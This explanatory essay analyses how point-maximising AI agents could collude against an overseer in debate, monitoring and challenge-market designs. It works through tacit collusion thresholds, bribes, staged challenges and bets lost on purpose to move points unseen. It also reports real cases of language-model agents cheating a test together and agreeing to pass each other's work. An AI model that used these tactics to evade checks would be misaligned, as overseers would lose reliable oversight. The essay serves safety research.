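# Collusion among AI agents that work only for points

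## Working for points, and what counts as collusion

AI agents are programs, now usually running on a large language model, that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The overseer is the person who assigns the tasks and wants them done well, or a system acting for that person. The overseer rewards agents with points, which can be a reward signal during training, a benchmark score, tokens or money. The scorer is the program, model or person that turns an agent's work into points. Collusion here means cooperation between agents that benefits them at the overseer's expense. In the simplest case, the overseer rewards two agents for reporting each other's mistakes, and both keep quiet about them.

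This matters because many AI safety proposals deliberately set agents against each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many promising approaches rely on AI systems not cooperating. One example is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work too hard for people to check unaided. If the agents learn to cooperate anyway, these safeguards may stop working without anyone noticing.

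### Paying for work that nobody can judge

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the overseer's difficulty through a story about hiring people much smarter than oneself. In *Adversarial collaboration*, a post from his AI control blog hosted on the website Arbital, the employer first wants a good layout for the components on a chip. This is easy to pay for because the employer can collect proposals, test them and reward people by the results.

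Then the employer wants a design for an AI that is smarter than anyone involved and will act on its own in the world. Testing no longer settles the matter, even after the fact. An AI that shared the employees' values instead of the employer's would want its makers to collect their reward, so it would behave well while somebody was watching.

The employer could instead reward only proposals that are understandable and clearly good. But then the employees would put their ingenuity into being convincing, and the more complicated the ideas get, the more easily a bad one can seem convincing. Developers of language models already have a version of this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes current training as teaching models to convince people that they have solved a problem, and quotes the evaluation group METR on agents that "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest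 tasks. The employer might set the standard so high that only good ideas meet it, though Christiano suspects that this could take more effort than coming up with the idea.

Christiano's remedy is to hire a second team. Team A earns its reward by offering an idea that the employer thinks is good, and team B by convincing the employer that it isn't. He would give team B every advantage he can, including more intelligence, more knowledge, more time to think, and the fullest possible view of team A's thinking. Since a critic that strong can probably find something wrong with anything, team A may answer objections and revise its idea, and team B has to find a significant flaw. Team B might also try emotional appeals, or insist that the flaw is real but too subtle to explain. For such cases he suggests a tie, in which the employer drops the idea but gives team B no reward.

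All of this depends on team B wanting team A to lose. Suppose the employer offers 10 points, which go to team A if the idea passes and to team B if it fails. Every point one team gains, the other loses, so no deal in points can leave both better off. But this opposition is easy to undermine. Team B may have its own reasons for wanting the employer to adopt a certain idea and make less effort to defeat it, and team A may propose that idea because it knows this. If team A can earn points on a second attempt after a rejection, it may not mind the rejection, which is why Christiano would use a new team for each round. The possibility of a tie also weakens the opposition, because a tie gives neither team any points. Both teams therefore want to avoid one, and could do so by taking turns to win.

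Christiano proposes countering ulterior motives with prizes so large that both teams care much more about winning than about which ideas the employer accepts. This may work, but it produces two teams that care about almost nothing except the prize.

### What the agents want

Christiano's Arbital post *Delegating to a mixed crowd* is mostly about a crowd in which one or two agents behave helpfully and the rest may be malicious. Near the end, he briefly considers a crowd whose members "only care about collecting as many points as they can" and warns that collusion then becomes a serious worry.

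A point-maximising agent works only for points. It has no stake in the overseer's project and no loyalty or ill will toward the other agents. A helpful agent wants the overseer's work to turn out well, whether or not anyone is scoring it. Agents with long-term aims of their own, often called schemers, value points at most as a means to those aims.

These agents respond differently when somebody offers them 3 points to keep quiet about a flaw. A helpful agent reports the flaw anyway. A point-maximising agent works out how many points reporting would earn and chooses whichever option earns more. A schemer is harder to predict because its choice depends on its aim. It might keep quiet even without the points if the flaw is useful to it, or turn them down and report the flaw to look trustworthy.

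In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws a similar distinction for real systems, between agents that covertly pursue the same goal across many contexts and agents whose goals depend on the context, such as strong reward-seekers. A reward-seeker is a trained model motivated to score highly on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward in training. Anderson thinks context-dependent agents can be dangerous too, and that a safety argument that rules out only coherent cross-context goals would miss them.

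The point-maximising agent is an idealisation, although some trained models do seek reward. The idealisation is useful to an overseer because enough points will change what such an agent does, and the overseer decides how many points most actions earn. Whether two of these agents will collude depends largely on whether each expects to earn more points by colluding.

### When silence pays

Take two point-maximising agents that check each other's work, and suppose that each has handed in something flawed. A flaw that nobody exposes leaves its author with 5 points. Exposure takes all 5 away, and the agent that does the exposing earns 2. With these invented numbers, one agent's points in a single round look like this:

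| | The other stays silent | The other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 5 | 0 |
| **Expose** | 7 | 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If these two agents meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to expose, since an agent that switches to silence drops from 2 points to 0. Both would do better by staying silent, at 5 points each, but either could then get 7 by exposing, and the overseer relies entirely on that temptation to prevent collusion. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. LibreTexts' *Cooperative Strategy (Collusion)* equates collusion with the outcome that is best for the players jointly, and notes that each is always tempted to cheat on it.

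When the same agents play repeatedly, each has less incentive to expose the other, because the other can respond in later rounds. For instance, an agent might stay silent until the other exposes it, then expose the other in every round after that. Whether this threat is strong enough to keep both silent depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round's points relative to this round's. At 0.9, ten points in the next round are worth nine now.

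If the discount factor is *d*, permanent silence is worth 5/(1 − *d*) to each agent. Breaking the silence brings 7 points at once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 7 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.4 or more. So two agents that value the next round at least half as much as this one can keep covering for each other indefinitely without sending a message. This is tacit collusion, which agents reach without any agreement, by responding to what the others do.

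Repetition doesn't make collusion inevitable, since exposing each other in every round is still an equilibrium. But an argument based on one round's incentives proves very little. Christiano calls such reasoning naive in Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*. The agents there maximise a discounted sum of rewards and can sustain cooperation by tit-for-tat, each repeating the other's last move.

A side payment, meaning points or favours that one agent gives another in return for silence or help, can have the same effect in a single meeting. Here the author of flawed work would lose 5 points if it were exposed, and the agent that could expose it would gain 2, so a payment of 3 leaves both better off, provided they can enforce the bargain. Whether such a payment is harmful depends on what it is for. Hammond and colleagues describe research on nearly the same mechanism as a remedy for conflict,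 in which agents learn to transfer utility to one another as an incentive to cooperate.

The overseer can close the gap by raising the reward for exposure from 2 points to 5. Then one agent gains exactly what the other loses, as with team A and team B, so neither a side payment nor a long run of silence can leave both better off than exposure would. But the critic then earns as much for discrediting good work as bad work if it can deceive the overseer, which again gives it a reason to use emotional appeals and claim flaws too subtle to explain.

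### The argument over the word

In ordinary English, collusion is a secret agreement, and some researchers keep secrecy in their definitions. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) says agents collude when they "secretly coordinate their actions" against the designer's intended rules, for their own benefit and at the expense of others. The definition also covers coordination that emerges from shared incentives without direct communication, though it is unclear what would be secret in that case.

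Still, secrecy has some merit as a test for collusion. Agents that divide up a large coding job would presumably have no need to hide it, while a monitor that withholds bad news about the agent it watches would. The monitor has to cooperate with either the agent or the overseer, and secrecy gives a reason to call only cooperation with the agent collusion. The test also fits current conditions, since people can usually stop coordination they can see, so the most worrying kinds would have to stay hidden.

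There are counterexamples in both directions. Friends who plan a surprise party have a secret agreement, but nobody accuses them of colluding. The dispute revived after July 2026, when OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to cheat on a test together. Anderson and many others called this collusion, although the agents showed little apparent interest in hiding from people. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when the agents reasoned about tampering with their transcripts, their target was the automated scorer, not humans.

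Hammond and colleagues drop the requirement. They grant that the word has no universal definition and generally refers to secretive cooperation at somebody's expense, but they use it for any "undesirable cooperation" between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a short description of research that the foundation would like to fund, has almost the same wording. Part of their reasoning is that the older definitions depend on things that AI systems may lack. An intent to collude is hard to find in a simple trading program, and existing law may not forbid what the program does.

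*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) gives a formal answer to the question of who finds the cooperation undesirable. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) sets out and criticises that answer. Of the three usual elements of collusion, which are secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at the expense of others, Foxabbott et al. keep only the last. They compare two joint policies, which are full plans of behaviour for everyone in the game. A change from one joint policy to another is weakly collusive if at least two colluders each end up with more and every victim ends up with less. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also equilibria. If the overseer is counted as a player who loses when flawed work gets through, the move from mutual exposure to mutual silence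 in the example above is weakly collusive. With repeated play and a discount factor of at least 0.4, it is strongly collusive.

The definition is precise but leaves open whose losses matter. If an agent tries to break into a data centre, a monitor reports it and people shut the agent down, then the monitor and the people gain at the agent's expense, so the reporting counts as collusion under the definition. After the July incident, some people concluded that collusion is simply cooperation we don't like. Everyday usage seems to work this way. Two firms that fix prices hurt outsiders, and two friends who improve one's business plan over dinner hurt rival firms, but only the price-fixing is called collusion.

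Rose and colleagues also object that defining collusion by gains and losses assumes each agent has a known utility, when language models may have no coherent one. They add that an agent may be a victim or colluder for only part of a game, and that the definition leaves out communication, without which, they argue, agents are merely coordinating. Under their own working definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated and then take actions that an external party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. Observing one another's past actions can be enough to count as communication. *Colosseum* (2026) also judges collusion from outside the group, describing a coalition that steers the system away from the objective its designers set.

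From here on, collusion means cooperation between agents that benefits them at the expense of the overseer whom the scheme should serve. Only the overseer's dislike of the cooperation counts. A monitor that reports to the overseer isn't colluding, and neither are agents that split up a task at the overseer's request, however closely they coordinate. The worry about utility is also much weaker when agents work for points, because the scorer counts the points.

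Collusion in this sense requires neither secrecy nor communication. Tacit collusion involves no agreement to hide, and an overseer who can't judge the work may read every message and still not know whether team B found no flaw or chose not to mention one. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, as might happen with two copies of one model that have never observed each other. If such copies let each other's bad work pass, Rose and colleagues would call it coordination, but the overseer would still end up with the same bad work.

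## A market where agents propose actions and challenge each other

Christiano's plan involves a mixed group of ten programs, each about as capable as a person. He wants useful work from them without first finding out which are helpful. His rough proposal, on Arbital, is to run them as a small market with points as the money.

### Proposing, pricing and challenging

Each agent starts with a budget of points and runs slowly by default, in its own environment. It can spend points on more computing power to think faster, so points are a resource as well as a score.

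At any time, an agent may propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it. The action might be an instruction for a robot, a message to show the overseer, or a change to the program that runs the market. The agent also names a price, its estimate of what the overseer would willingly pay for the time the agent has spent on the idea. Any other agent can challenge the action or the price. The two agents then argue their cases before the overseer, who decides.

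If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the overseer gives the proposer points. If one succeeds, the action doesn't happen and the proposer has to compensate the challenger. They can settle the amount by a similar argument, and may transfer many more points to each other while they argue.

After the starting budgets are handed out, the agents as a group gain points only when the overseer accepts an action. Challenges only move points between agents. Ten agents that pooled their interests would therefore have no reason to challenge each other and would want a high price for every action.

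Christiano guesses that the scheme would work if and only if the agents' arguments work. That is hard because the arguments may be extremely frequent and complicated, the agents may be extremely smart, and the overseer wants to spend almost no time listening. He proposes to address this by making the agents bet.

### Betting on what the judge will believe

Christiano had described the betting in an essay from 2014, which he reposted as *Of arguments and wagers* (2020). Alice and Bob disagree, and both want to convince Judy, who has less time and knows less about the subject. Judy asks each of them to bet $100 that she will take their side once she has heard the arguments. If either refuses, she can call the matter settled without hearing them. The bet is about what Judy will come to believe, so nobody needs an independent source of truth to decide who won.

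Judy can learn more from the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to risk $200 to win $100, which makes sense only for someone who expects to win at least two times in three. They can't both be right about that. Judy can accept both bets, collect $200 from the loser, pay $100 to the winner, and keep $100 whichever side she picks. This guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage. It pays her for listening to Alice and Bob without giving her a reason to favour either one.

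In general, if Alice thinks she will win with probability *p*, Bob thinks he will win with probability *q*, and the total at stake in each bet is *S*, Judy can make up to *S*(*p* + *q* − 1). If Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and Judy values the time a hearing takes at 30 points, she needs at least 150 points at stake in each bet to break even.

At very small stakes the odds mean little, because Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent just for the chance to persuade Judy. So Judy keeps raising the stakes. If the two sides' odds nearly meet, she adopts them as her estimate without hearing the case. Otherwise the gap eventually becomes large enough to pay for her time, and she hears the case.

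Betting on a whole argument saves some time, but Christiano expects to save much more by letting the agents bet on its parts. If Alice summarises a study, Bob can offer a summary that he thinks is fairer, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. In Christiano's example, they disagree about the number of trees in North America. They can split the question by country, then by region, until they are arguing about the trees on one hill, which is easy to resolve. Neither should bet much on a lie about the total if the other can trace the disagreement to a single hill. Judy has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start, so Bob can't win by revealing later that he meant a word in a technical sense.

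For a long argument, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. The starting pool is the total time she is willing to spend, and an agent that runs out of points can make no more claims. If there are *N* comparable claims, he would limit the stake on each to 1/√*N* of the pool, so that luck doesn't decide the outcome. The limit uses a square root because an agent that makes *N* even bets of *s* points each typically ends up about *s*√*N* points ahead or behind. With a pool of 1,000 points and 100 claims, the limit is 100 points per claim. The stakes can then total 10,000 points, so 1,000 minutes of attention can cover claims that would have taken Judy 10,000 minutes to check. Where claims rest on further claims, this gap can grow exponentially.

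The saving comes entirely from arguments that Judy doesn't hear, which also makes the scheme vulnerable. If Alice and Bob quote the same false odds, Judy sees no gap between them and adopts those odds. A commenter, cousin_it, objected that Alice and Bob can cooperate to mislead Judy on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, but conceded that two experts who both want a false "yes" are a problem even on a yes-or-no question. In general, he wrote, "you are banking on there being some density of experts" who argue for the truth because it is true.

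### One helpful agent among ten

This example shows how much that one expert contributes, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Christiano. One of ten agents proposes a worthless action and asks for 80 points for it. The loser of a challenge gives the winner 50 points, and a justified challenge wins 90% of the time.

A challenger therefore gains 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 points on average. A proposer certain to be challenged loses 50 points nine times in ten and collects 130 the other time, 50 from the challenger and 80 from the overseer. That averages −45 + 13 = −32 points, so the proposer does better by proposing nothing.

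So far, the market doesn't require a helpful agent. If the agents meet only once and can't make deals, a point-maximising agent that notices the flaw will challenge, because a challenge earns it 40 points and silence earns it nothing.

Deals change this because the ten agents have more points to share if none of them challenges. If one does, the group gets 8 points in total on average, since the 50 only moves from one agent to another and the group gets the 80 one time in ten. If all ten stay quiet, the group gets the full 80, or 8 points each. Any one agent would still rather take 40 for challenging than 8 for staying quiet, so the proposer has to find a way to make each agent keep the deal.

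Collusion is easiest when only one other agent understands the action well enough to challenge it. The proposer can give that agent 41 points and keep 39. If two agents understand it, either could still challenge alone, so each will want at least 40 points, which leaves the proposer with nothing. Buying off all nine separately would take 360 points. Adding agents therefore makes collusion harder, but only if they can spot the flaw.

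But the proposer can instead offer all nine other agents a single deal. It announces that it will go ahead only if they all agree to an equal split, with a fine for any agent that agrees and then challenges. An agent that refuses gets nothing, because the proposer then drops the action, while an agent that agrees gets 8 points, so all nine should agree. The fine has to be only a little over 32 points, which is how much more an agent would get by challenging than by keeping the deal. The agents could hold deposits to cover the fine or, if they will meet again, rely on the threat of leaving any agent that breaks the deal out of later ones.

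One helpful agent ruins this arrangement because it won't take a bribe to stay silent, and the deal works only if every agent does. Once a challenge is certain, the proposer gains nothing by bribing the other agents, so they may as well race to challenge first.

The helpful agent can do this only if the overseer usually recognises a good argument. Suppose a justified challenge wins only 70% of the time. Challenging still earns 20 points on average, but proposing rubbish now earns 4 even when a challenge is certain, so agents keep proposing it. The proposer breaks even when justified challenges win about 72% of the time. If they win less than 50% of the time, the helpful agent loses points on average by defending the overseer, and eventually has too few left to continue. Christiano's condition that the arguments must work is therefore quite demanding.

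He also suggests using the arguments to identify which agents want to be helpful and removing the rest, though he allows that perhaps none is reliably helpful in every context. If all the agents care only about points, none of them wants to be helpful.

### Settling without the judge

Christiano encourages Alice and Bob to settle some disputes themselves. If each expects to win with 60% probability and they go to Judy, she gives both of them unfavourable odds and keeps the surplus from their disagreement. They can do better by researching the question further, consulting an expert, or giving Judy a few points for her opinion on one key issue. Christiano calls this "talking it out". Between honest people it seems like a clear improvement, because Judy gets better odds and spends less time.

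Point-maximising agents have the same incentive to avoid Judy's fee, but no reason to do the research. The easiest way for them to stop disagreeing is to agree on arbitrary odds. Judy sees their odds converge in either case, so she can't tell from the odds whether the agents learned something or just agreed on a number and split the fee they saved.

In the 80-point example, a settlement is worth a lot more than the judge's fee. Once an agent has filed a challenge, the proposer expects to lose 32 points if the case goes ahead and to gain 80 if the challenger withdraws, so it would give up to 112 points for a withdrawal. The challenger will accept anything over 40. If they settle at the midpoint of 76, the proposer still keeps 4 points and the challenger makes almost twice what an honest challenge would have earned. Filing a challenge becomes a way to ask for a bribe. Another agent could then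 file its own challenge and ask for a second bribe, unless a settlement prevents further challenges, and Christiano doesn't say whether it does.

The overseer could hear a random sample of settled disputes. Arbitrage profits wouldn't compensate for the attention this takes, but Christiano accepts something similar in his replies to cousin_it. He thinks that if the agents who believe the truth won't risk enough points to make up for Judy's time, she is stuck unless she is willing to risk some of her own attention.

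Agents can gain by agreeing on a number even when events settle their bets. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) considers forecasters who are rewarded separately for accuracy and can misreport together to raise their total reward whatever happens. The paper also constructs reward rules that prevent this, but those rules need an outcome to score against. Judy's bets can be scored only against her own opinion, and only if she hears the case.

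### Losing on purpose

If the overseer forbids agents to give each other points, they can still transfer points by losing challenges on purpose. An agent that owes an ally 50 points proposes something obviously bad, the ally challenges it, and the ally wins the 50 points. To the overseer, the market appears to be working, because the record is the same as if the agent had made an honest mistake and the ally had caught it.

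The agents can also make transfers through bets, with one agent backing a claim it knows Judy will reject. Judy takes an arbitrage profit if she hears the case, so the transfer isn't free, but the agents pay for fewer hearings with one large bet than with many small ones. Christiano proposed the 1/√*N* limit to control luck, but it also makes this collusion harder by forcing the agents to split a large transfer into smaller bets and pay for more of Judy's time.

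Agents can deliberately lose bets to reward others for staying silent, and also to concentrate the group's points in one agent. If ten agents start with 100 points each and nine of them collude, one of the nine can end up with close to 900 points, against 100 for the remaining helpful agent. The richer agent can buy more computing power and lose more arguments before it runs out of points. In the comments, cousin_it worried that the odds would depend on who is richer and so more tolerant of risk. Christiano answered that the poorer side only needs enough points to risk the value of Judy's time, because she will then hear the case.

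That protects a helpful agent with a small budget in any single argument. Over many arguments, however, a run of bad luck that would barely reduce the rich agent's budget can leave the helpful agent unable to challenge at all.

### Staged challenges

Two allies can also stage a challenge to earn points, with one proposing a bad action and the other catching it. If the winner's points come from the loser, the pair gains nothing, because one gains 50 points and the other loses 50. But if the overseer provides the 50 points itself to encourage criticism, and doesn't penalize the proposer, the pair gains 50 points each time. If there is a penalty, the pair still gains whenever the reward is larger than the penalty.

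An overseer may still want to fund rewards for checking, since an agent that checks only good work would otherwise earn nothing for it. Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from a blockchain, plants errors so that checkers can earn rewards. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), it forces the agent solving a task to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and whoever challenges that answer wins a jackpot. People who submit tasks fund the jackpots through a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost.

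Truebit's designers expect solvers to challenge their own forced errors, and try to keep extra accounts from helping. If *k* accounts challenge, each gets the jackpot divided by 2^(*k*−1). Two accounts get half each, so a lone cheat gains nothing by adding a second account, and three get a quarter each. But an attacker can file a hundred challenges, reduce everyone's payout to almost nothing, and drive honest checkers away before submitting a false answer. To prevent this, the designers propose that checkers choose tasks at random. With an average of five independent checkers per task, the chance of catching the false answer is over 99%. Staging a real error loses money because the solver's lost deposit exceeds what a challenger can earn.

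A dishonest proposer can protect itself by staging a challenge against itself, even if the challenge earns nothing. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, analyses optimistic rollups, which process transactions off the main blockchain and accept the posted results unless somebody challenges them. The proposer deposits *D*, and a successful challenger gets a share *α* of it. If an honest challenger appears, a dishonest proposer can challenge itself from a second account and win before the honest challenger does. It then loses only (1 − *α*)*D*, and Lee finds that *α* is close to 1 in most real systems.

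The same trick works in the 80-point example, even with a helpful agent present, if only the first challenger is rewarded. The proposer's ally challenges first, and the pair's expected result goes from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 8. The ally could do even better by arguing badly on purpose. If no one can challenge again after a failed challenge, the action goes through and the pair collects all 80 points. Rollups are less exposed to this because a program checks the disputed step, whereas Christiano's overseer has to rely on the arguments.

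Systems already in use discourage one party from acting as both proposer and challenger by giving the challenger only part of what the proposer loses. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* describes a service that supplies blockchains with outside information. If a proposer and a disputer each put down $10,000 in tokens and the disputer wins, the disputer gets back $15,000 and UMA keeps the other $5,000. UMA says it has this rule so that a proposer that disputes itself loses money, in this case $5,000. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* describes a much smaller reward, 1% of the confiscated deposits, because an attacker can sometimes profit by putting down the honest side's deposits too. Arbitrum refunds honest defenders' deposits, but the reward is so small that they need some other reason to defend the system. Arbitrum therefore relies on helpful agents, as Christiano does, but to a lesser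 degree.

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) requires that honest challengers don't lose money and that cheats lose at least a set share of the deposit. In theory, a range of rewards can meet both conditions. Suppose there are ten challengers, four of them colluding with the proposer, with a deposit of 100 and a cost of 2 per challenge. If all ten share the reward equally, honest challengers break even once it reaches 20. For the cheats to lose at least 70, the reward can't exceed 75, because they recover four-tenths of it. Any reward from 20 to 75 therefore meets both conditions.

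Collusion is much harder to prevent when only one winner is paid. If the proposer can sell the right to go first, its allies can always outbid honest challengers because their payment stays within the group. Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers collude and that an honest challenge always exposes the fraud. Point-maximising agents may satisfy neither assumption.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) again uses outside funding, with a language model as judge. Traders bid stakes for the right to dispute the model's decision, and a successful disputer gets the stake back plus a small reward from the platform's transaction fees. This design doesn't require traders to report honestly on one another. But if one trader could plant misleading evidence for an ally to overturn, the platform would have to make planting it cost more than the reward.

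### What Christiano leaves open

Christiano calls his market "still underspecified". He gives no starting budgets or price for computing power, and no rule for several agents challenging at once. He also doesn't say how Judy should estimate how long a hearing will take before deciding whether it is worth her time. She might guess, or the agents might bet on it. The separate environments would make bargaining harder, but he doesn't say what messages or transfers the agents may exchange.

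He hopes that the market can repair itself. An honest agent that notices a way to manipulate the rules can propose a fix, as long as its starting budget is large enough to convince the overseer. A point-maximising agent would compare what it would spend on the fix with its share of the profits from leaving the problem alone. Worse, agents may also propose changes to the market's own program. If none of them is helpful, they could propose a rule that increases all their rewards and let it pass unchallenged.

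### Later versions and tests

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a simpler game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, like the contest between team A and team B, but it has no price for the agents to inflate and no accepted action whose proceeds they could share.

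Some later work deliberately drops that opposition. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports competing debaters that faked evidence, made overconfident claims and repeated each other's arguments. Its alternative rewards both debaters for reducing uncertainty about the right answer, and asks them to check quotations and point out weaknesses on both sides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation. It also finds that learning through debate is brittle when the verifier's feedback is noisy. Cooperation is attractive here because the agents want the right answer. Agents that want only points would cooperate on whatever answer scores best, and a shared reward makes that easier.

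Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) partly tested the betting idea with language models in *From Competition to Coordination*. They had one copy of a model state a probability and another copy argue to move it as far as possible, and repeated this for up to ten judgments, or until the last three were within 0.2 of each other. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models, depending on the test, with smaller gains and some losses for the GPT and Llama models. The results suggest that such exchanges can help an honest model correct itself. But Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies took part in good faith and did not explore adversarial behaviour, so they did not test a conspiracy like Alice and Bob's.

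Agents do sometimes challenge each other with something at stake. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows one claim in a lasting society of language-model agents, where agents can register claims about patterns and others can challenge them under fixed rules. After a challenge, the agent that made the claim carried out a clause it had registered in advance and refuted its own claim. An overseer can't learn from one case how many bad claims the other agents let pass.

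*Sticky Collusion* (2026) addresses the worry about silence more directly. Pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged each other's work and could talk beforehand. They were told to base each verdict on the partner's complete log. Some pairs instead agreed to accept each other's work, and the collusion persisted after the experimenters removed the incentive for it or replaced the partner. A pure point-maximiser would have no reason to keep colluding once it stopped earning points for it. For trained models, correcting the incentives may not be enough to end collusion that has already started.

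## Two agents who can stop each other from stealing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, warned that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it safely with two or more. Christiano replied on Arbital, in *On heterogeneous objectives*, by defending systems whose parts pursue different objectives. He points out that such systems are common. For example, self-driving cars have separate components for vision, control and route planning, and no precise definition of driving well. He considers collusion the most principled objection to these designs. He uses a game about cookies to present the case for that objection, then explains why he isn't convinced.

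Every day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, that agent earns 1 point and the thief loses 2.

Suppose the two agents play for a single day. If one tries to steal, the other earns 1 point for stopping it and nothing for looking away, so it stops the theft. The would-be thief expects this and leaves the cookie alone, because being stopped would give it −2 points and doing nothing gives it 0. Both agents finish with 0 points, although they would have finished with 1 each if both had stolen and both had looked away.

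The owner of the cookies seems to need no other guard, because each agent can stop the other from stealing. Christiano then shows how the agents can get around this safeguard, rules that method out, and finds another way around it.

### Promises and repeated play

The agents might be able to make binding promises. If each commits to stopping the other if and only if the other stops it, both can steal safely. Christiano expects them to find any available way to make this commitment, because each has a strong incentive to do so. With these payoffs, a promise from only one agent isn't quite enough, because the other would earn 1 point either by going along with the plan or by skipping its own theft and stopping the promiser's.

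Language models make good use of such commitments. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four games where individual and joint interests conflict. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everybody does), the models averaged 0.07 when they played once and couldn't make deals. When they could propose and vote on payments that depended on each player's action, the average rose to 0.80. This shows that the models can make deals, but because nobody in these games loses when the players cooperate, it doesn't show that they are willing to cheat an overseer. Tewolde and colleagues do warn that the cooperation could take the form of collusion.

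If the overseer rules out promises, the agents can still threaten each other, as long as they meet every day. Suppose both steal and look away each day, on the understanding that one stopped theft ends the arrangement forever. Colluding pays 1 point a day, which is worth 1/(1 − *d*) at a discount factor of *d*. An agent that betrays its partner steals its own cookie and also stops the other theft, so it earns 2 points that day and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore lasts if

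1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, or *d* ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible because, to carry it out, the agents only have to go back to stopping every theft, as they would if the game lasted a single day.

Milder punishments work only if the agents are more patient. If a betrayal suspended the thefts for one day, the traitor would gain 1 point today and lose 1 tomorrow, so it would come out ahead whenever it valued tomorrow's point less than today's. A two-day suspension deters betrayal if *d* + *d*² is at least 1, which means a discount factor of about 0.62 or more.

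More generally, suppose each agent gets *s* points a round while colluding, *b* points once for betraying the other, and *p* points a round after the collusion breaks down. Then collusion lasts if *d* is at least (*b* − *s*)/(*b* − *p*). This threshold is 1/2 for the cookies, and 0.4 for the two agents that covered for each other's flawed work for 5 points a round.

Economists use the same calculation for firms that keep prices high without an agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) also gives a threshold of 1/2 for two firms that share a market equally, where a firm that undercuts the other takes the whole market once and then faces a permanent price war. With *n* firms the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.67 for three. It rises because each extra firm reduces the share a firm keeps by colluding and increases what it can take from the others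 by undercutting them. Ivaldi and colleagues also caution that the theory can identify which outcomes firms could sustain but is little help in predicting which one they will settle on.

The same calculation applies to the market of ten agents in Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*. Suppose they let a worthless 80-point action through every round and split the points equally, so each gets 8. An agent that challenges instead can expect 40 points once, and nothing afterwards if the others never include it in a deal again. Staying silent is at least as good as challenging if 8/(1 − *d*) ≥ 40, so *d* must be at least 0.8. The agents no longer need the deposits or fines that a single deal required.

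If all *n* agents can spot the flaw, the threshold is 1 − 2/*n*, or 0.6 for five agents and 0.9 for twenty. The proposer may be harder to keep loyal than the others. If the overseer gives all 80 points to the proposer and the rest have to trust it to share them, the proposer can gain 80 by cheating. It then needs a discount factor of 0.9 to resist. One helpful agent still prevents the arrangement.

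These thresholds are less demanding than they sound, because the discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round. At 0.8, the agents can expect to play five rounds in total. A market that handles hundreds of proposals with the same ten agents would give them far more rounds than that.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated play, with a 0.8 chance of another round after each one. The models' average rose from 0.07 to 0.59. It reached 0.99 in a simulated population where the models that earned more points gradually replaced the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference. But with that game's payoffs, cooperation can last whenever the chance is above 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would stop cooperating if another round were too unlikely to sustain it.

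The overseer might try to prevent collusion by announcing when the game will end. In the last round, nobody can punish a betrayal, so both agents should betray. Since they will betray in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

In practice, many language models don't follow it that far. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play repeated games with a known number of rounds. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Some of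 the frontier results rest on only one trial per setting, and those models played against fixed strategies instead of each other. Still, if two agents behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, an overseer who relied on a known end date to break up their collusion would mostly have protected only the final round.

### Agents that can read each other

Christiano's next fix is to let the agents meet only once, which removes the threat of retaliation. But if they can see each other's reasoning, they may be able to make promises after all. An agent could adopt a false belief, or rewrite its own policy, so that it really will look away, and the other agent could see that it had done so. Agents that can't read each other's thoughts might do the same by talking, provided that lying takes some extra mental work. If they can observe each other in any way, they can use that to send messages. All of this requires agents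 that can deliberately distort their own beliefs or policies, which Christiano thinks is impossible for many kinds of minds.

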